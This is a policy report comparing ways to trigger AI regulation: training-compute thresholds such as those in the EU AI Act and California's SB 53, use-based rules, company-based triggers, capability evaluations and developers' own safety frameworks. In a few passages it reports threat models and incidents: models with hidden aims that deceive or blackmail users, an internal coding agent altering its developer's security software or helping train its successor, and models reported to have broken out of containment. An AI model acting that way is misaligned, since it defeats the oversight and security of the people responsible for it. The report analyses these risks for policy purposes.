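# Regulating AI by model capability or by use and deployment context

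## What does it mean to regulate a model, a use or a company?

A law that regulates artificial intelligence (AI) can apply to a model, which is the trained software that produces text, images or computer code, to a use of that software, such as screening job applicants, or to the company that builds it. The condition that brings a person, company, model or use under a law is the law's regulatory trigger, and existing laws have widely different triggers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has more than one kind. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by what they can do, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) starts from the amount of computation used to develop a model and adds a test of the developer's revenue. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that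 American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The media call them all "AI legislation", whether they regulate a model, a use or a company.

### From one model to many products

Older AI systems mostly did one job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes their production as tightly integrated, from choosing the data to building the model. A regulator investigating a credit-scoring system could usually find the maker, the product and its purpose in one place.

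A general-purpose model can do many different tasks well. One company, the developer, trains it once, and other companies then build it into thousands of products. For the most advanced models, training and the work around it cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that only five to ten American firms can do it. Companies that build on the model need far less money. Some fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on material from one field. Others connect the unchanged model to databases, software tools and a user interface. The deployer, at the end of this chain, is the organisation that puts the finished system to use.

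*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not what customers will do with the models, while users know exactly how they are using a model but may not know its flaws. A law aimed at the developer therefore binds the party with the technical knowledge, while one aimed at the deployer binds the party that knows what is at stake.

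The EU gives separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out. A "system" is the model plus whatever a company has built around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that a vague boundary between model and system can put duties on the wrong party, impose them twice or leave a gap. A deployer can also become a system's provider under EU law, and take on the provider's duties, if it substantially modifies the system or changes its purpose.

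### When a law can take hold

A legislature can intervene while a developer is training a model, when the developer releases it, when somebody uses it, or after it has done harm.

During training, a law can require the developer to notify an authority, run tests or protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) from theft. SB 53 applies this early because its definition of a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has begun to train a large enough model. Release is when outsiders get access, and a law can make it conditional on published test results or a licence. The EU's term is "placing on the market", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as first making a system or model available in the EU. Months can pass between training and release, and the developer may already be using the model for its own work during that time. A law that applies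 only from release will miss this internal deployment.

At the point of use, a law can require the deployer to complete an impact assessment or ban the use, as Illinois did with AI therapy chatbots. After harm occurs, courts and prosecutors apply whatever law covers the injury. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats a pending case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, as a test of how well laws written for human conduct work when applied after the fact to the conduct of models and agents.

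Curl and Rozenshtein divide the same field by actor, starting earlier in the supply chain with chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers. As a rule of thumb, they hold that interventions become blunter the further upstream they go. Images of child sexual abuse are harmful whoever makes them, so restricting the model itself blocks little that anyone should want. But whether a fabricated video is satire or disinformation depends on how people distribute and receive it, which a model developer cannot know in advance. Downstream interventions can be more precise, but somebody has to monitor an enormous number of individual uses.

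Lawmakers also face a trade-off between preventing harm and waiting to respond to it. Prevention is most valuable where harm is fast or irreversible, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and they will often predict badly with a general-purpose technology. Waiting lets them learn from real cases, but people are harmed in the meantime and then need the money and patience for a lawsuit.

### Triggers and duties

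A law's trigger determines who or what the law covers, and its duties are what the law then requires. The two can concern different things. SB 53, for example, applies when a model's training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, but its duties fall on the company. The company must publish a short report when it releases a new model of this kind, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

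If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the duties extend to how it runs itself. It must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and the risks from its own use of its models. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it has set another reasonable schedule. Employees who report dangers get legal protection. Much of this would make sense even for a company with no new model to release.

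Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of hybrid two months before California enacted it, as a sensible intermediate step towards laws triggered by features of the company itself. Their own proposal can work the other way round, with a trigger based on the company and a duty concerning its models. The law would cover a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and the company might have to publish a document for every model it offers the public, setting out how that model should behave. A law triggered by use can also impose duties on the companies that supply the system. HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025, would have placed duties on the developers and distributors of systems for consequential decisions, as well as on the businesses using them.

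A legislature can change a law's coverage without changing its burden, or the reverse, though objections to the two are easily confused. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most advanced models that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois, whose governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, also requires AI companies to submit their safety practices to an independent audit. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires this. An audit is a heavier duty, but a state could add one without extending its law to any more companies.

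### Capability, propensity, purpose and context

Debates about what should trigger regulation often blur four properties that affect how dangerous an AI system is. One is capability, which is what a model can do at its best, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software. Another is propensity, which is what the model tends to do when several actions are possible. Two models might be equally able to break into the bank, but only one might do so when instructed to finish an unrelated task quickly.

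A security team and a criminal may look for the same flaw, one to repair it and the other to steal. Use-based rules depend on this difference in purpose, and the EU's legal test is the provider's purpose. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. Deployment context is broader and covers who uses the system, for what, and with which tools, permissions and supervision. The same model is less dangerous in a chat window than when it has a password to a bank's servers and runs without supervision.

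"Regulating by capability" is ambiguous because most laws of this type set thresholds for training compute rather than measure what a model can do. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26. Compute serves as a proxy for capability because more of it has generally meant a more able model, and developers know roughly how much they have used before anyone has tested the finished model. But Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that no research identifies 10^26 as the point where catastrophe becomes likely. Supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 California bill that used the same number, mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the next generation of models.

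The alternative to a compute threshold is to apply the law based on a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do at its best. This comes closer to measuring what lawmakers care about, but it gives developers a reason not to test their models, because a dangerous result would bring legal duties. A compute threshold creates no such incentive, although a company can still try to stay just under it.

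### One model in three settings

Suppose a developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, has revenue of several billion dollars and spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small firm uses the model to draft job advertisements. A bank uses another supplier's software, which includes the model, to screen job applicants. The developer runs the model on its own systems as a coding agent, which writes and executes software without supervision.

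| Trigger | Drafting advertisements | Screening applicants | Coding agent inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer covered, firm not | Developer covered, bank not | Developer covered, if the law reaches internal use |
| Measured capability | Developer covered if the model crosses the line | Same | Same, if testing comes before internal use |
| Use | Probably nobody | Bank, and often its software supplier | Nobody, unless the law names this use |
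| Company | Developer covered, firm not | Developer covered, bank not | Developer covered |
| Harm already done | Firm, if the advertisement is unlawful | Bank and possibly its suppliers | Developer, once somebody has suffered harm and traced it |

Writing the job advertisement is an easy case under most use-based rules. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes placing targeted job advertisements and filtering applications, but not writing the text. HB 1709 was less clear. It defined a "decision" so broadly that, as Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, an employer might have had to complete an impact assessment for letting a language model help with a job description. Firms that met the federal definition of a small business would have been exempt.

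Use-based rules exist for cases like the bank's screening. The system might reject people for their race, sex or age, and that risk depends at least as much on the bank's criteria and applicants as on the model. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, and California has issued rules on automated employment systems. The EU lists such screening as high-risk, though DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* records that it has postponed the duties for uses on that list until 2 December 2027. None of the triggers aimed at the developer would make anyone check the bank's rejections. But the bank and its supplier cannot guard against discrimination entirely on their own, because they rely on the developer for assurances about how the model behaves.

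How the coding agent is regulated depends heavily on the wording of the law. Suppose the developer runs it for six months before selling the model. Under SB 53, the public report would not be due during that time, because the California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but the summaries of internal risk would be. In the EU, a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* exempts a developer's own model while it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The same recital keeps models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones, under their obligations. A use-based law could also cover the agent, but only if lawmakers had listed unsupervised software development alongside hiring and lending. A company trigger would not require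 lawmakers to anticipate uses, and it could cover staff vetting and security as well as the agent, but it would not help the bank's applicants.

The choice matters more if the system may have aims that nobody gave it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules at the point of use are poorly suited to this danger, because the aims would form during training, users could seldom detect or correct them, and the system might deceive or blackmail the users themselves. Hidden aims would also matter differently across the three settings. A model that writes advertisements has little room to act on them. A coding agent inside the developer might alter the company's security software or help train its successor, but an ordinary list of regulated uses leaves this setting out. That favours rules that reach the developer before release. The damage would still depend on deployment context, because an agent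 that cannot reach the network or change important code without a person's approval has fewer ways to pursue any hidden aims.

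## How do training-compute thresholds work, and how well do they track capability?

A developer can estimate a model's training compute with a short multiplication, often before training starts. The result is a much rougher guide to the model's capabilities. It looked even less reliable as a guide in December 2026, when the developer Anthropic disclosed that many of its recent models had needed little compute.

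### Counting the operations

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. In training, the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter so that the next prediction is better, and that takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

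training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is usually accurate enough to show which side of a threshold a model is on.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameter count by the token count and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure.

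The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months later. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design sends each token through only a few of its component networks, so about 37 billion parameters are active at a time. Multiplying six by the active parameters and the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used. A regulator who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 still beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks and came close to the best closed models of the time.

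A cloud company that knows nothing about a model's design can still estimate its training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 chips, and more in practice, because real training runs use only part of a chip's top speed.

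### What happens when a model crosses the line

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

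The provider can contest this presumption under Article 52 by arguing when it notifies the Commission that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

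*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold but gives no formula for when or how far to move it. Ansari also reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. As of September 2026, the threshold in force was still 10^25, according to a table in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026).

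For 15 months, the United States had a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. A separate rule covered owners of very large computing clusters, whatever they ran on them. These rules mostly required reporting and had no equivalent of the EU's duty to reduce risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remains in state law, including California's SB 53.

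### What counts as training compute

Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. The largest disagreement is over how much of a model's development to count. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the 6 × N × D formula gives a good estimate of the compute used. Post-training then includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

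Recital 111 of the AI Act favours counting the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data (training text written by another model). Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone. They argue that the research linking compute to performance covers only that stage, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, and that regulators could hardly remeasure a model every time somebody fine-tuned it. The second argument is weaker now than when they wrote in 2024, because developers have since begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which can require a model to generate enormous numbers of attempts.

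Other questions affect the count too:

- A company may fine-tune a model that somebody else trained. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat that company as the provider of a new model if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute.
- Developers run many experiments and abandon some training runs before settling on a recipe. The recital does not settle whether these belong to the final model's total.
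- Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, which makes each operation cheaper. A plain count treats a cheap operation and an expensive one alike.

Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little, because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so leading models would soon exceed any threshold they had narrowly missed. That reasoning is weaker if developers can improve their models without using much more compute.

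### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from about mid-2025, has 33 entries, and the group could not rule out another 22. Most of the figures are rough because developers rarely publish the inputs. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when the group tested it on models whose compute it knew. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26.

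Only forecasts are available for later dates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. If these forecasts are right, a threshold that once covered a handful of exceptional models will cover many more, and regulators will have to raise it or hire a lot of staff.

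But the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP may be growing more slowly than that. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less. These included models that advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. A commenter replied there that "most" means the largest Claude models could still be above the threshold.

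### The case for compute as a first filter

Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to pretrain a model and how well it predicts text it has not seen. Models that predict better also tend to be better at many tasks. Heim and Koessler argue from this that compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a regulator's attention. More capable models can do more damage if somebody misuses them, or if they pursue aims their developers did not intend. People also rely on them more, so their failures do more harm.

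The strongest part of the argument for compute thresholds is probably that developers can estimate training compute in advance, because they have to plan their chips, data and model size before they start. This gives regulators time to prepare. Regulators can't evaluate a model's capabilities until it exists, or count its users until it is on the market. Heim and Koessler accept that measured capabilities would track risk more closely, as would "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for improvements in training methods. But both are much harder to measure, and a first filter has to work early and be inexpensive to apply.

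They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will generally get a weaker model. The threshold also exempts small developers, because compute costs money. Epoch AI cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and it estimates that model's training compute at 3.6 × 10^25. Reaching 10^25 at that time therefore cost roughly $10 million, which is more than hobbyists and most university groups could afford, but not more than a well-funded start-up could.

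Outsiders could check a developer's training compute, as Heim and Koessler claim, but this is not yet established practice. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Ansari's hardware study reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report on it. The EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent way to verify the figures developers report. Even specialists like Epoch AI have had to guess at the compute behind most leading models.

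Heim and Koessler propose that crossing a compute threshold should trigger notification, evaluations and a risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. They would allow precautionary safeguards from the start, provided the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. They think most AI regulation should not depend on compute.

### Gaining capability without crossing the line

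Better training methods are the most serious problem for a fixed compute threshold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the published model designs and public training data for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same scores on fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute needed in 2019. At that pace, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 would take less than a quarter as much by December 2026.

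That calculation extrapolates a long way from small experiments. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) explains that many improvements also work better at larger scale, so the gains at leading companies could be bigger. This partly supports the case for thresholds, because a developer using far less compute than the threshold would gain less from the same improvements. DeepSeek-V3 and the 2026 Claude models are better evidence of what has happened near the thresholds, and both suggest that a strong model can be trained with less compute than a threshold set with earlier models in mind.

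Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, is a route that takes less compute. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 10 billion tokens of worked solutions. Writing each token takes about two operations per parameter, so this takes 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on those solutions takes another 1.8 × 10^21. If the small model's original training took 2 × 10^24, the total is about a fifth of the EU threshold, including the compute used to generate the synthetic data, which Recital 111 suggests counting. The total excludes the much larger amount of compute used to train the large model. Distilled models usually remain weaker overall than the models they learn from, but they can come close in the subject they were taught.

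Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between compute and capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 predicted unseen text about equally well after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) interprets OpenAI's figures for 2023 to late 2025 similarly, concluding that pretraining hardly improved, except in the larger GPT-4.5, while the finished models improved enormously. A law that counted only pretraining compute would have treated most of these models as near equals. The EU's broader count includes reinforcement learning, but an operation used for it may add far more or far less capability than one used for pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates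 that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

None of these laws counts the computation a model uses to answer, which Ansari's *Beyond Training* identifies as their clearest gap. A model can use more computation by reasoning for longer before it replies or by attempting the same problem many times. Suppose it finds a working attack on a piece of software in one attempt out of 100, and a program can check automatically whether the attack works. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%, without any further training. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that uses much more computation on each answer. The developer pays for training once, but somebody must pay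 for the extra attempts every time, which limits how many people can use the ability.

The threshold also applies to one model at a time. A company could connect ten specialised models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and have one divide up the work while others write code, search for errors and test the results. Their training would total 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as Llama 3.1 405B took, but none would exceed the EU threshold. A modest model can also become more capable when a company gives it tools, a memory and the ability to act repeatedly. Its training compute stays the same, although the danger may come as much from the surrounding software as from the model.

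### What the 2026 acceleration means for a fixed threshold

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both. OpenAI published the scores of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

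The loss data cannot establish that compute thresholds are now out of date, because loss measures the result of pretraining, which a developer can improve by using more compute or by using it better. If OpenAI's models improved because it used far more compute to train them, a fixed threshold works as intended, since the better models cross it. Capable models stay below the threshold only if better methods reduce the compute needed to train them.

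*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, combines the two. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once and increased its compute in quick steps. If so, the sharp bend is largely one company catching up. *Don't Worry About the Vase* also raises doubts about the measurement, because the test sample was small and OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into tokens, though its author thinks the acceleration is probably real. McCandlish's disclosure is more direct evidence against a 10^26 threshold, because it concerns compute itself and attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

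METR's finding matters more for how often lawmakers should revisit the threshold. A threshold that takes two years to amend could work when models improve slowly, but be badly wrong after nine months of progress like that of 2026. Nine months is too short a period to tell whether the new pace will last.

Lawmakers could base the threshold on loss instead of compute, so that the law covered a model once it predicted text well enough. A better training method would then bring a model closer to the threshold instead of helping it stay below. But loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, and scores from different companies are hard to compare because their tokens and test data differ. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply to Pachocki and called loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as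 the basis for a limit. One drawback, as Lorica summarises the argument, is that companies limited in pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Loss also lacks the main practical advantage of compute, which is that a developer can calculate it before training. A developer can forecast loss, but has to train the model to measure it.

### How good does a first filter need to be?

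Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, because a filter that only selects models for a closer look does not have to measure danger precisely. Similarly, an age limit for a medical screening test does not have to identify who is ill. If the filter selects a harmless model, the developer files a notice, runs some tests and shows that the model poses little risk.

This answer works well when the filter selects too many models, provided the first duties are light. It suits the 2023 US executive order, which mainly required developers to report information, better than the AI Act, where crossing the threshold also brings a duty to reduce risks. The EU softens that duty by letting providers contest the presumption.

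The reply is much weaker when the filter selects too few models, because the regulator never takes a closer look at the ones it misses. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. They also explain why it is not obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it because more small developers will cross any given threshold. Evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless is also a reason to raise it.

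People were making both arguments in late 2026. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish argues that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models, and that it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

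David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller companies with rules meant for the most advanced systems, while rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10^27, about 100 times above the proposed threshold. The concern about small companies is reasonable, and it will grow as computing gets cheaper. But the hundredfold gap does not hold for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which were less than ten times above the threshold, if they were above it at all. Limiting the rule to large developers would answer much of the objection, but it would miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

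On this evidence, 10^26 is too high to be the only trigger for a law about the most capable models. The EU's 10^25 is a more useful first filter, though DeepSeek-V3 was already below it in 2024. A regulator relying on either number needs another way to cover models that prove more capable than expected from their compute.

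## Can a law be triggered by measured capabilities?

Testing models is the obvious way to catch what a compute threshold misses. If lawmakers fear AI systems that can break into computers, they could write a law that covers any model able to do so. But a company needs to know exactly when such a law applies to it, and settling that takes five decisions. For hacking, they might go like this:

1. Lawmakers name the ability, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing code that exploits it.
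2. A regulator chooses a test, say 100 real programs on a sealed network, each with a flaw the model has never seen.
3. The regulator sets the level that counts as dangerous, such as working attacks on 20 of the 100 programs without human help.
4. The developer, a government body or an outside evaluator runs the test with agreed tools, time and number of attempts.
5. The law attaches duties to a score above that level, such as protecting the weights from theft or limiting who can use the model.

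These numbers are invented, and 20 has no more scientific basis than 10^26 FLOP. But the score has the advantage of measuring hacking ability directly. A developer that trained an excellent hacking model with little compute would cross this threshold while staying well below the compute threshold.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) rank three kinds of evidence from cheapest and crudest to most expensive and informative: training compute, general benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and tests of specific dangerous abilities. They would use compute only to set a minimum level of control and rely mainly on the dangerous-capability tests to identify the models that need the tightest restrictions.

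### Turning scores into a threshold

The most detailed public design uses general benchmarks. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked it out in an external study for the European Commission, which has not adopted it. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A statistical method called principal component analysis then gave them the single weighted score that best captured the differences between the models:

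score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The regulator picks a reference model, and any model whose overall score is at least as high has "high-impact capabilities". As an illustration, the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. DeepSeek-V3 qualifies with a score of 1.83, while Llama 3.1 405B does not, with 0.52. Under the compute threshold, Llama 3.1 405B qualifies and DeepSeek-V3 does not. On this evidence, a capability threshold corrects the misclassifications that result from a compute threshold.

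Measuring capabilities can also produce errors of its own. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, came third from bottom with −2.66, behind models a small fraction of its size. It kept reaching its token limit before giving an answer, and Hobbhahn and colleagues say their set-up was broken for this model. They also suggest saving money by running the cheapest benchmark first and dropping any model that scores below about 65% on it. R1 scored 50%, so a regulator using this shortcut would have excluded one of the strongest models on the list at the first step.

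The study recommends updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. It treats a benchmark as used up once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. The threshold would rise as the leading models improve, which fits the EU's focus on the most advanced models. A rising threshold is less suited to regulating danger, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. A threshold for a dangerous ability should therefore depend on how well society can defend itself, and should not rise just because other models improve.

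### What EU law already allows

The AI Act is already triggered by capability, at least on paper. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if suitable technical methods, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them. But the article doesn't specify a benchmark or score, so a company below the compute threshold has nothing definite to measure its model against.

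The same article lets the European Commission designate an individual model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in *Annex XIII* include the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

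The user criteria make this broader than a pure capability trigger. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another external study for the Commission, justifies counting users on the grounds that some risks, such as those from a model's biases, become systemic only when very many people use the model.

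According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a designated company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

The Commission appears never to have designated a model this way. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document had made the designation criteria a lower priority for the year. The scientific panel has existed only since June. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission, 25 November 2026) describes the panel's work so far and mentions neither a designation nor a formal alert. There is also no sign of the required public list. The power could still cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, but nobody knows how strong the evidence would need to be.

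The European Commission has moved faster on its powers to investigate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out what the Commission can demand when it evaluates a model. The company may have to provide the same access its own employees have, including to the weights, the source code and the machines that run the model. The Commission can make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch the evaluators at work. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with the company in the previous 12 months. If the Commission finds initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

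The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The panel later contributed questions for requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of containment. These requests for documents and answers fall far short of a regulator running its own test and imposing duties based on the score.

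### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

For now, developers write most of the capability thresholds that affect real decisions. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act, builds on this practice by requiring each signatory to write its own risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though the company can add other measures, such as the model's propensities. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so that the company decides in advance what it would do if the model reached it.

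Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks of this type. In all three, as Toh and Jain note, reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security and tighter controls on release. The companies revise the wording often. In the versions they published during 2025, the main thresholds looked like this:

| Company | Examples of thresholds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; automating the work of a junior AI researcher | A higher "AI Safety Level", with stronger protection of the weights and against misuse |
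| OpenAI | "High": removing existing obstacles to severe harm, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. "Critical": opening up entirely new routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release at High, and already during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels", such as giving enough help with major cyberattacks to add harm on a severe scale | Stronger security and a safety review before release |

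These thresholds are judgements, not test scores. Staff decide whether a model is "significantly helping" after looking at many tests, and two careful teams could disagree about the same model. The policies also differ in which risks they cover. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for hacking, although the company promised to keep assessing it.

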